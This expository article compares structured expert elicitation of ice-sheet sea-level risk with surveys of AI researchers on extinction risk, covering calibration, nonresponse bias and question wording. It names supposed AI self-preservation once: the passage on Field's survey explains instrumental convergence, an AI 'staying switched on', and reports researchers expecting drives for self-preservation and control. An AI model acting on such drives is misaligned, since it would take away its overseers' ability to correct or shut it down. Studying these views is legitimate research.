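# Structured expert elicitation for climate tail risks and surveys of AI researchers: how the methods compare

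## Why experts were asked: ice sheets and advanced AI

Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgments. Analysts use it when they need a number for a decision and can't get one from measurements or models. They have applied it to earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, vector-borne disease and the security of nuclear waste. Since the early 2010s, climate scientists have also applied it to the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, where ice loss could raise sea level this century by a few centimetres or by well over a metre.

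Much of what people quote about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence also comes from experts. The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. The typical respondent, a researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, puts the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%. Like the ice-sheet figures, the AI figures attach probabilities to extreme outcomes that nobody has observed, but the procedures behind them differ a good deal. The climate scientists tested their experts on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who did well, while AI Impacts doesn't test its respondents and counts every answer equally.

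### What ice-sheet models could not do

An ice sheet gains mass when snow falls on it (accumulation) and loses mass when meltwater runs off its surface (runoff) and when ice flows into the ocean (discharge). The sea rises when the losses exceed the gain. Process models compute these changes from physics, given a path of future temperatures. They work tolerably for the middle of the range of outcomes but have not worked for the upper end, mainly because of discharge.

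Where an ice sheet meets the ocean, it often continues as a floating shelf. Because the shelf is already afloat, its melting adds almost nothing to sea level, but it presses back against the ice behind it and slows its flow, an effect called buttressing. Warmer water can weaken buttressing, but by how much is one of the things glaciologists know least about. Loss of buttressing can also set off self-reinforcing processes. Parts of the Antarctic ice rest on ground that lies below sea level and gets deeper inland. As the ice edge retreats there, it stands in deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster, which causes further retreat. Glaciologists call this marine ice-sheet instability. A more speculative idea, marine ice-cliff instability, is that once the shelves have gone, the exposed cliffs may be too tall to support their own weight and may collapse one after another.

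The ice-cliff idea shows how much a single uncertain mechanism can change a projection. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first model to include it, in 2016, projected that Antarctica alone would add 105 cm to sea level by 2100. Five years later, the same modellers published a revision with a 95th percentile of 60 cm. Other glaciologists dispute whether the mechanism matters for today's Antarctic ice sheet at all.

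More observations might settle such disputes. When Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues reviewed the field in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), satellites had monitored the ice sheets for about 25 years, too short a period to cover their natural fluctuations. Nobody could therefore tell how much of the recent ice loss came from a changing climate and how much was what the paper calls "ice sheet weather". Conditions at the base of the ice, which help determine how it responds to warming, are inaccessible and probably always will be. The models also had a poor record. In the 1990s, satellites detected rapid changes in Greenland and in the Amundsen Sea sector of West Antarctica that no model of the time reproduced. A 2021 comparison found that few state-of-the-art models matched observations, and it remained uncertain even whether the Antarctic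 ice sheet was raising or lowering sea level.

The models leave out some relevant evidence. Around 14,500 years ago, the sea rose by 2 to 4 cm a year for several centuries, 8 to 15 metres in all. One or more ice sheets must have become unstable, but it is unclear which ones or how. Modellers can do little with this fact because they don't know what mechanism to put into the code. A glaciologist can still use it to widen an estimate of what might happen next. The best reason to ask experts when the models fall short is that they have relevant knowledge nobody has managed to formalise.

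Policymakers needed estimates in the meantime. In 2008 a group of glaciologists considered the most extreme physically plausible response of the ice and judged a sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 implausible. They attached no probability to that limit, so it was of little use to an engineer weighing the cost of a higher sea wall. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave probabilities in its 2013 report, but only for the middle of the distribution. For its highest emissions pathway, it put the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at 6 to 35 cm, with a median of 19 cm. It called this the "likely" range, which Bamber and colleagues read as the 17th to 83rd percentile. On that reading, the contribution has about a one in six chance of exceeding 35 cm, but the range does not show whether it would then be 40 cm or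 2 metres.

### Quantiles, tails and good judges of uncertainty

The ice-sheet elicitation published in 2019 provided estimates beyond the IPCC's likely range. The table shows its estimates beside the IPCC's, with a dash where the IPCC's range stops.

| Ice-sheet contribution to sea level by 2100, in cm | 5th percentile | 17th | 50th (median) | 83rd | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2013, highest emissions pathway | – | 6 | 19 | 35 | – |
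| 2019 elicitation, +2 °C | 3 | 12 | 26 | 53 | 81 |
| 2019 elicitation, +5 °C | 7 | 22 | 51 | 112 | 178 |

Each entry is a quantile, the value that a quantity has a stated chance of falling below. In the bottom row, the experts' pooled judgment was that with 5 °C of warming, the ice sheets have a 95% chance of adding less than 178 cm to sea level by 2100 and a 5% chance of adding more. The range from 7 to 178 cm is a 90% credible interval, meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside it if the experts have judged well. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond such limits. This distribution is lopsided, with its 95th percentile 127 cm above the median and its 5th percentile only 44 cm below. Someone who knew only the best guess of 51 cm could not tell how long the upper tail is.

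Planners usually want to know the chance that sea level will rise by at least a given height, which can be calculated from the same distribution. Bamber and colleagues did this in 2022 for sea-level rise from all causes under the 5 °C scenario. The chance of at least 1 metre is about 50% by 2100 and about 90% by 2150. For at least 2 metres, it is 10% and 30%.

Expert elicitation depends on experts judging their own uncertainty well, which is a different skill from knowing a lot about ice. Suppose an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of a hundred quantities whose true values later become known. If the expert is well calibrated, about five of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, about half below the median, and about five above the 95th percentile. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so perhaps thirty true values fall outside them instead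 of about ten.

But an expert can achieve calibration just by giving enormous ranges. A forecaster who predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be between −40 and +50 °C will rarely be wrong. So analysts also want informativeness, which is high when an expert's distributions are concentrated, though they should be no narrower than the evidence allows.

### Two elicitations and a widening range

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall carried out the first of the two ice-sheet elicitations before the 2013 IPCC report and published it that same year. For the second, 22 experts met in 2018 at two workshops, one in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. They gave separate estimates for each ice sheet and each physical process under two warming scenarios, in which temperatures level off in 2100 at either 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial levels.

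In the table, the ice sheets' median contribution is 26 cm at +2 °C and 51 cm at +5 °C, with 95th percentiles of 81 cm and 178 cm. Bamber and colleagues then added the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, which brought the 95th percentile of the total at +5 °C to more than 2 metres, the height that the 2008 group had thought implausible. The distribution is much wider for 2200, when the ice sheets' median contribution at +5 °C is 1.3 metres and the 95th percentile is 7.5 metres.

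The 5 °C scenario is a little warmer than the IPCC's highest pathway, so the table's rows do not match exactly. Bamber and colleagues adjusted for this and still put the top of the likely range at 94 cm, far above the 35 cm total of the components of the IPCC's estimate.

The comparison with 2013 is more surprising. The later study produced a wider range of outcomes than the earlier one, even though it assumed less than the earlier study's 3.5 °C of warming and followed five more years of research. Bamber and colleagues conclude that the experts had become less certain, chiefly about how the ice flows. This is plausible, because modellers had spent those years adding new feedbacks, such as ice-cliff collapse, that experts in 2013 had less reason to consider. Some of the widening may also come from a change in method, since the second study asked experts how far the different processes would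 move together, while the first relied on simple assumptions about this. Credible intervals from such studies call for caution because they cover the uncertainty that experts are aware of when they answer, which can grow as they learn more about a young field.

In a 2022 follow-up, Bamber and colleagues used the same judgments to identify which processes caused the spread. The two main ones for this century were surface melting in Greenland and the flow of ice out of West Antarctica. Greenland melting had a median contribution to sea level of 4.4 cm by 2100 at +2 °C, with a 95th percentile of 36 cm. West Antarctic ice flow had a median of 4.8 cm and a 95th percentile of 42 cm. In the experts' rankings of what drives Antarctic ice flow, buttressing by ice shelves was the dominant uncertainty, but not all the experts completed that part of the questionnaire, and Bamber and colleagues treat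 the rankings as indicative only.

Greenland's place on the list puzzled the researchers, because glaciologists regard surface melting as well understood and easy to model. But they point out that models given the same weather data for 1980 to 2012 had produced runoff estimates that differed by a factor of three. Those estimates depend heavily on how much sunlight the surface reflects, which modellers have to tune. The experts' wide ranges may therefore have been a fair judgment of how reliable the models are.

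The experts expected the East Antarctic ice sheet, the largest by an order of magnitude, to add little to sea level this century. For 2200 in the hotter scenario (+5 °C), their median estimate of its contribution is still only 6 cm, but the 95th percentile is 398 cm, which means they saw a one-in-twenty chance of about 4 metres or more. A central estimate would miss that risk, and so would a "likely" range, since the 83rd percentile is only 19 cm.

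### The surveys of AI researchers

The early years of an ice-sheet simulation can be checked against satellite data, but there is not even a poor simulation of advanced AI's effect on human survival. Researchers instead collect the opinions of people who work in the field. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This finding is a policy preference and gives no probability of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave probabilities over three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. Catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, a far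 lower threshold than extinction.

ESPAI remains the usual reference for extinction risk. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. In late October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". Researchers in 2026 kept using the 2023 round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, takes its survey estimate of when human-level AI will arrive from that round, and a November 2026 paper on extinction risk uses the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. The most cited figures are therefore three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

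*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes that round in full. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading venues answered the survey. The survey included several differently worded questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

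Survey respondents also estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents from two venues, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2060.

AI Impacts reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, and that no round has produced a median below 5% on any such question. This steadiness is odd because the forecast arrival of advanced AI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The medians are consistent with researchers holding a stable view of the danger regardless of when advanced AI arrives, but also with people choosing 5% when they think something is unlikely and do not want to dismiss it.

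Individual answers vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of 241 AI models to one of the ESPAI questions with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it in 2023. Respondents gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...". The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

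The range from 0% to 70% shows how much respondents disagreed with one another, whereas the 7 to 178 cm in the sea-level table expresses the combined uncertainty of a pool of experts about a physical quantity. The two 5% figures happen to match, but they were calculated differently. The 5% in ESPAI is the median respondent's answer, while the 5% chance of more than 178 cm comes from a weighted combination of experts' full probability distributions.

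### Elicitation or opinion survey

An elicitation differs from an opinion survey first in its purpose, which is to learn about the world through people. It succeeds only if the resulting probabilities are good, whereas an opinion survey succeeds if it accurately reports what a group of people think, even if they are wrong.

Some surveys of AI researchers clearly belong to the first kind. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries that included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team that ran it explicitly says the answers are valuable for what they show about researchers' perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power.

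ESPAI is harder to classify. Its respondents give probabilities and dates, as they would in an elicitation, but they aren't tested on how well they judge such things. AI Impacts defends asking them anyway in two ways, which suggest different classifications. One defence is that the survey disproves a once-common belief that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. An opinion survey is enough to show this. If four in ten researchers put the risk at 10% or more, the belief is false even if those researchers have no skill at forecasting.

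The other defence is that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and many well-informed people often guess better than whoever is in charge. Accuracy matters for this defence, but AI Impacts sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". Readers who put the 5% into a cost-benefit calculation are using the survey as an expert elicitation, whatever its makers intended.

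Whether that does harm depends on how much the formal procedure adds, especially in the tail, and there is a good case that it adds a lot. When people estimate the middle of a distribution, some guess too high and others too low, so a large sample cancels much of the error. But if most experts in a field are overconfident and make their ranges too narrow, a larger sample doesn't correct the error, which shows up at the 95th percentile. Testing the experts is a way to find out whether they are overconfident.

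The argument against testing experts is that the test may measure the wrong skill. Analysts can only score experts on questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, so the questions cover the recent past or the near future. An expert who judges last decade's ice loss well may be no better than others at judging whether East Antarctica will start to collapse in the 2100s. The two ice-sheet studies used the same general method a few years apart and still produced clearly different ranges, so a formal protocol can't make up for knowledge the field lacks. The surveys of AI researchers may fall short of the ice-sheet standard at every step, but it is unclear how much meeting that standard would improve judgments about events that nobody has ever seen.

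## Who is asked and how much work they do

The organisers invited 31 glaciologists to the 2018 ice-sheet workshops, and 22 came. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take the 2023 round of ESPAI, and 2,778 answered. The glaciologists worked for two days, while the typical AI researcher finished in about 15 minutes.

### Picking the glaciologists

The supplement to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, explains how the organisers chose experts. They wanted people who were still doing research on ice sheets, judged by publications over roughly the previous five years and by involvement in joint projects, such as comparisons of ice-sheet models. They also looked for a mix of ages, genders and specialisms, and tried not to take several people from the same research group. Of the nine invited experts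 who did not attend, four were unable to and five did not wish to.

The panel had 22 experts. In the organisers' experience, about six are enough to work with, and beyond 20 each extra expert adds little to the quality of the pooled estimate. The supplement doesn't derive these numbers, but shared errors may explain why extra experts add so little. Glaciologists read the same papers and use the same models, so they make some of the same errors, and averaging doesn't remove them. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the typical error of the average is 65% of a single expert's for six experts, 58% for 20 and 55% for 2,778.

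The organisers excluded the judgments of two of the 22 experts because of misunderstandings. One, a European, acknowledged when asked that they had understood accumulation, runoff and discharge differently from how the questionnaire defined them. The other, an American, misread the baseline for measuring changes, which was the state of the ice sheets in 2000–2010, and there was no time to correct the answers. The table of scores has 20 rows, as expected, but its caption refers to 21 experts. The caption probably still includes the American, since the accompanying text mentions 13 American and eight European experts. The discrepancy does not affect the published estimate, which draws on only eight experts, all of them in the table.

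### Two days or sixteen minutes

The experts began preparing months ahead with a briefing note, dated September 2017, that contained sample questions and explained the method. The workshops took place in Washington in January 2018 and near London in February. According to Bamber and colleagues, the experts first discussed the questions as a group to clear up ambiguities. They then answered in private, which makes it harder for a senior or confident colleague to sway the others' estimates. They had no time limit and took about 6 to 8 hours. At the end of the first day, the organisers pooled the answers into provisional distributions, which they presented to the experts on the second day. The experts could then discuss the results and revise their own judgments, but few made any changes.

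The feedback session barely changed the estimates, perhaps because the earlier discussion had already settled the misunderstandings, or perhaps because people dislike revising a number they have written down. The organisers did learn from the session why the experts had answered as they had.

The experts had six to eight hours to give 264 numbers. They estimated three quantiles for each of 72 quantities (three processes on three ice sheets, under two temperature scenarios and at four dates), which makes 216 numbers. The other 48 were quantiles for 16 seed questions, whose true answers the organisers could check. This left less than two minutes per number, even before counting time for the questions about how the processes vary together and about the experts' reasons.

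Grace and colleagues estimate that the median ESPAI respondent took 16 minutes. In total, the AI researchers spent roughly 740 hours, compared with 130 to 180 for the glaciologists. But they worked alone, without colleagues to argue with or an organiser to explain definitions. AI Impacts tried to compensate by having test respondents talk through the questions aloud before the survey. Even so, about 200 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one impossible set of answers, in which the chance that AI would have reached a milestone fell over time. Grace and colleagues could discard those answers because they contradicted one another, but could not detect a respondent who misread a definition and then answered consistently, as the European glaciologist seems to have done.

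### Twenty thousand invitations

In 2023, ESPAI's organisers tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In all, 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

The AI survey's organisers offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a trial on a twentieth of the list found that the offer brought in substantially more replies than no payment. They also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part. It also linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so recipients could have found out more.

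AI Impacts kept the survey short by putting most questions to a random subset of respondents, so only 1,321 people answered the extinction question that Kauk later used. Most of the others received one of two variants of it. AI Impacts reports that 95% of all respondents answered some version of the question, though some readers took the smaller numbers as a sign that people had skipped it.

The AI Impacts survey's 15% response rate is not unusual for a mass survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The UCL survey had a 4% response rate. Still, the medians AI Impacts published describe the field only if the 85% of researchers it reached who did not reply think much as the respondents do.

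### The people who did not answer

Non-response bias distorts a survey's results when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Critics of ESPAI suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more willing to take part, which would raise its risk estimates.

Few people gave up when they reached the questions about extinction, so sceptics quitting at that point cannot explain the median estimate of 5%. Of those who answered anything, 95% got to the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the question had been among the least worried. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

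The results are also hard to attribute to committed worriers. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, 53% of the other respondents must have done so too, since 57.8% of all respondents did. The median without that group is therefore still at least 5%.

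Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see who was missing. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps probably had little effect on the risk figures. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median answer of 10% on the extinction questions, so more replies from them would have raised the result. Highly cited authors answered much like everyone else, though 48% of people with at least 20 years in their area gave an answer of 5% or more, compared with 58% overall.

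AI Impacts puts most weight on the respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject. They are unlikely to have filled in a survey out of concern about AI risk, and their median for extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" it was 9%. (On the separate question about extremely bad outcomes, the paper's appendix contradicts itself. One table has 71% of the people who had thought a lot giving more than 10%, while another puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%.)

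All of this evidence comes from people who replied or from public facts such as gender and employer, so it doesn't show what nonrespondents think. A researcher who finds the topic silly may ignore the email, yet look the same in a demographic comparison as a colleague who answered. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve gave any, which is too few to support a conclusion. Two of them said one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

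A little hidden selection in who replied would be enough to change the exact median. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were 1.37 times as likely to reply as those who put it lower, only half of the people contacted put the risk that high, and any larger gap would bring the true median below 5%. With 15% replying overall, that ratio means response rates of about 17% and 13%. The gaps in response rate between men and women and between academia and industry were wider.

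The finding that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk is much more reliable. On the question that everyone was asked, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the true share were only one in ten, worried researchers must have replied more than five times as often as their colleagues, at rates of roughly 57% and 10%. That is very hard to believe, since the invitation mentioned no risks.

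A better way to test for nonresponse bias is to pay researchers more to reply. In an online discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic proposed drawing a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. The critic estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on respondents, so this would be cheaper if fewer than about 35% replied. AI Impacts itself mentions paying some people much more than $50 as a way to estimate the bias. If a group with a far higher response rate gave the same median, there would be little reason left to suspect that nonresponse had skewed it.

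### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe?

Ice-sheet specialists study the subject they are asked about, but it is less clear that AI researchers do. To qualify for ESPAI, a person needs one recent paper at a leading venue, which may be about speech recognition or faster training. Whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe also depends on what companies and governments do with it. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of these non-technical matters.

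Many AI researchers do not know the literature on the risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted, most of whom were authors at one of the ESPAI conferences. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The idea is central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Only 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. The paper's abstract gives this 21% as the share who had "heard of" the idea, which understates how many had. A third were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem, the general problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

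People who knew these concepts were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" view was only 0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short warnings about technology or a neutral news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions, though a few minutes' reading may be too little to change them. Quite a few respondents must also have come across the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

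Surveys could instead go to people who work on AI safety full time. In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. These figures are far above ESPAI's, although the outcome is broader than extinction.

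Specialists in AI risk have thought harder about the question than almost anyone, but many of them chose the job because they already believed the danger was large. Surveying only them therefore biases the results toward high estimates of risk. Glaciology has less of this problem, since a person can spend a career studying ice flow without first deciding that West Antarctica will collapse. A survey of published AI researchers in general also avoids it, but includes many people who have hardly considered the question.

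### A panel and a census

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone in a field, so ESPAI is close to a census of opinion. In a census, every author counts equally and a larger sample gives a more precise result. Each missing reply is a possible source of error, because the people who answer are taken to represent those who do not.

The ice-sheet organisers wanted to estimate sea-level rise, so their panel had to cover the relevant knowledge but did not have to represent the profession. The absence of the five experts who declined affects the estimate only if they knew or believed something that nobody on the panel did. A good check on a panel is therefore to recruit a second one and compare the results, though few projects can afford to. European authorities once required this for a study of nuclear accidents, in which separate teams recruited separate experts, and Bamber and colleagues report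 that the results converged strongly.

In the ice-sheet study, the American and European experts met separately but under the same organisers. The table shows each panel's estimates of sea-level rise for 2100 at +5 °C, in centimetres, with more weight given to its best-scoring members. The estimates exclude the continuation of the 2000–2010 rate of ice loss.

| Source of ice loss | US median | US 95th percentile | European median | European 95th percentile |
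|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 18 | 100 | 15 | 53 |
| West Antarctica | 18 | 68 | 23 | 106 |
| East Antarctica | 3 | 21 | 2 | 44 |
| All three | 48 | 157 | 42 | 198 |

Bamber and colleagues point out that the American and European totals are fairly close. But the Americans saw the greatest danger in Greenland and the Europeans in West Antarctica, so the totals agree partly because these differences cancel out. Only two Europeans scored well enough to count in the study's main estimate, so the European columns probably reflect the judgments of very few people.

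AI risk has a rough equivalent, in which two surveys of much the same small community produced medians that differ by a factor of three. The MIRI researcher's survey had a median of 30% and a mean of 40%. About nine months earlier, another team had asked 75 people, many of them from the same organisations, about the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and their median was 10% and their mean 23%. The earlier question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should, if anything, have produced higher answers. The MIRI researcher's survey included more MIRI staff, who gave very high estimates, but its median is still 26% without them and the people who named no employer. The answer formats also differed, and the cause of the gap is unclear.

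## What is asked and how wording changes the answer

The glaciologists at the 2018 workshops gave estimates in millimetres of sea level rather than the probability of a disaster. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) prints one question, about Greenland, in full. The expert assumes that the world warms by 5 °C by 2100 and estimates how much Greenland will have added to sea level by then, compared with 2000–2010. The expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% values separately for accumulation, run-off and discharge.

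### Greenland's discharge in millimetres

For discharge, the experts' weighted answers were 0, 64 and 291 mm. The last figure means they saw a one-in-twenty chance that, if the world warms by 5 °C, faster ice flow from Greenland will add more than 29 cm to sea level by 2100. Scientists can measure this contribution, so glaciologists at the end of the century will be able to check whose range contained it.

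The organisers specified a temperature path rather than emissions. Had they specified carbon dioxide emissions, each expert would also have needed a view on climate sensitivity, which is how much warming a given amount of the gas causes. Two glaciologists who agreed about ice could then have given different numbers because they disagreed about the atmosphere. Because the temperature path was fixed, the 291 mm is not a forecast, and planners still have to decide how likely 5 °C of warming is.

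Fixing the global temperature left some climate uncertainty, because the poles warm faster than the world as a whole and each expert chose how much faster. *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise*, by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, reproduces the rationale questions in which the organisers asked experts to write down the factor they had used, so that readers could at least see where the assumptions differed.

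The comparison with 2000–2010 gave all the experts the same starting point. According to the figures the workshops adopted, in an average year of that decade Greenland gained 700 billion tonnes of ice from snowfall and lost 400 billion to run-off and 500 billion to discharge. The net loss of 200 billion tonnes raised the sea by 0.56 mm a year. An expert who expected the glaciers to keep flowing at the same rate would write 0 for discharge, so the pooled 5% value of 0 means a one-in-twenty chance that the flow slows overall. The analysts added the existing loss back afterwards, which raised Greenland's total by 2100 by 56 mm. Without an agreed baseline, some experts might have included the existing loss and others only the increase, and the analysts could not have told from the numbers alone which each expert had done.

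Asking about each process separately shows a difference in risk that a single question about Greenland would have hidden. For Greenland's run-off, the pooled values were 2, 109 and 738 mm, so the upper tail is much longer for surface melting than for ice flow. Analysts can still rebuild the total from the three parts if they know how strongly the parts are correlated.

Even this careful wording left it unclear whether experts should estimate the total ice discharge or its effect on sea level. The questionnaire defined discharge as the ice that crosses the grounding line, where a glacier lifts off its bed and begins to float. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, so when it leaves, seawater fills part of the space and the sea rises by less than the volume of ice lost. At the second workshop the organisers noticed this ambiguity and asked all 22 experts which they had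 estimated. Eighteen had estimated the effect on sea level and four the total discharge. One of those four had a large weight in the final result, so the organisers used output from an ice-sheet model to convert that expert's Antarctic figures.

### Four versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts randomly assigned the three versions of ESPAI's extinction question, all of which concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts also asked everyone about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, having them divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives the 2023 results.

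| Version | Cause of the outcome | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run impact | high-level machine intelligence | none | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

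Limiting the question to catastrophes within a century reduced the share of people who gave a probability of at least 10%, as it should. The median probability for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in general. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be the more probable of the two.

The doubling of the median reflects a small shift in answers. So many people answer exactly 5% or 10% that the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of respondents give at least 10%, and here that share went from 47% to 51%. Chance alone could produce a four-point gap between samples of this size. But the 2022 respondents, though far fewer, also gave medians of 5% and 10%, so there may be a small real effect, perhaps because naming a cause can make an outcome easier to imagine.

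The long-run question seems to have had the opposite effect. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and gave a probability for any extremely bad outcome, so their answers should, if anything, have been higher than on the general version. Their mean was 9%, compared with the 16.2% that Kauk calculated for the general version. The format is a likely reason, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and every percentage point they gave to the extremely bad outcome had to come from a better one.

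None of the versions makes clear what "severe disempowerment" means. If AI systems permanently made every important decision while people lived long and comfortable lives, some respondents would count that as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction and others wouldn't. AI Impacts chose the broad phrase to include any future that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and suspects that the share may be low because some respondents described other kinds of disaster in their comments. News reports that present the 5% as the risk of extinction therefore go beyond what the respondents said.

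Respondents also had to choose their own assumptions about how capable the AI would be, when it would arrive and what governments would do about it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained about this in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He also objected that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The complaint about capabilities and dates is fair, since respondents who imagine different AI systems are answering different questions. But specifying a mechanism might not lower the estimates, because the loss-of-control version of the question comes closest to specifying one and had the highest median.

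Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because respondents can answer without accepting the assumption, just as the glaciologists did not have to believe in 5 °C of warming. Such an assumption does harm mainly when readers forget it and quote the answer as an unconditional forecast. But the glaciologists had a temperature path to work from, whereas ESPAI's respondents were told only that the machines would exist "at some point".

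Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see an existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. In that part of the survey, Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and AI Impacts defend the choice of topics well, but they don't answer Dietterich's further point that few respondents analyse the risk carefully and that the survey doesn't require them to justify their numbers. AI Impacts asked only a random subset of respondents extra open-ended questions, while the ice-sheet organisers asked their experts which processes they thought would matter most and whether any scenarios beyond their 95% values deserved attention.

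A glaciologist gives three values to describe how large something will be. An ESPAI respondent gives a single probability of extinction, which is enough to state a belief about an event that either happens or doesn't. But that number doesn't show how much thought the respondent gave it. One researcher may have worked through several scenarios before writing 5%, while another may have quickly picked a smallish number. Asking for the lowest and highest probability that a respondent would consider reasonable might help to tell them apart.

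### The same milestone at different dates

The largest framing effects AI Impacts has found in its own surveys are in questions about dates. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach each one. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability that it would be feasible by the end of each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

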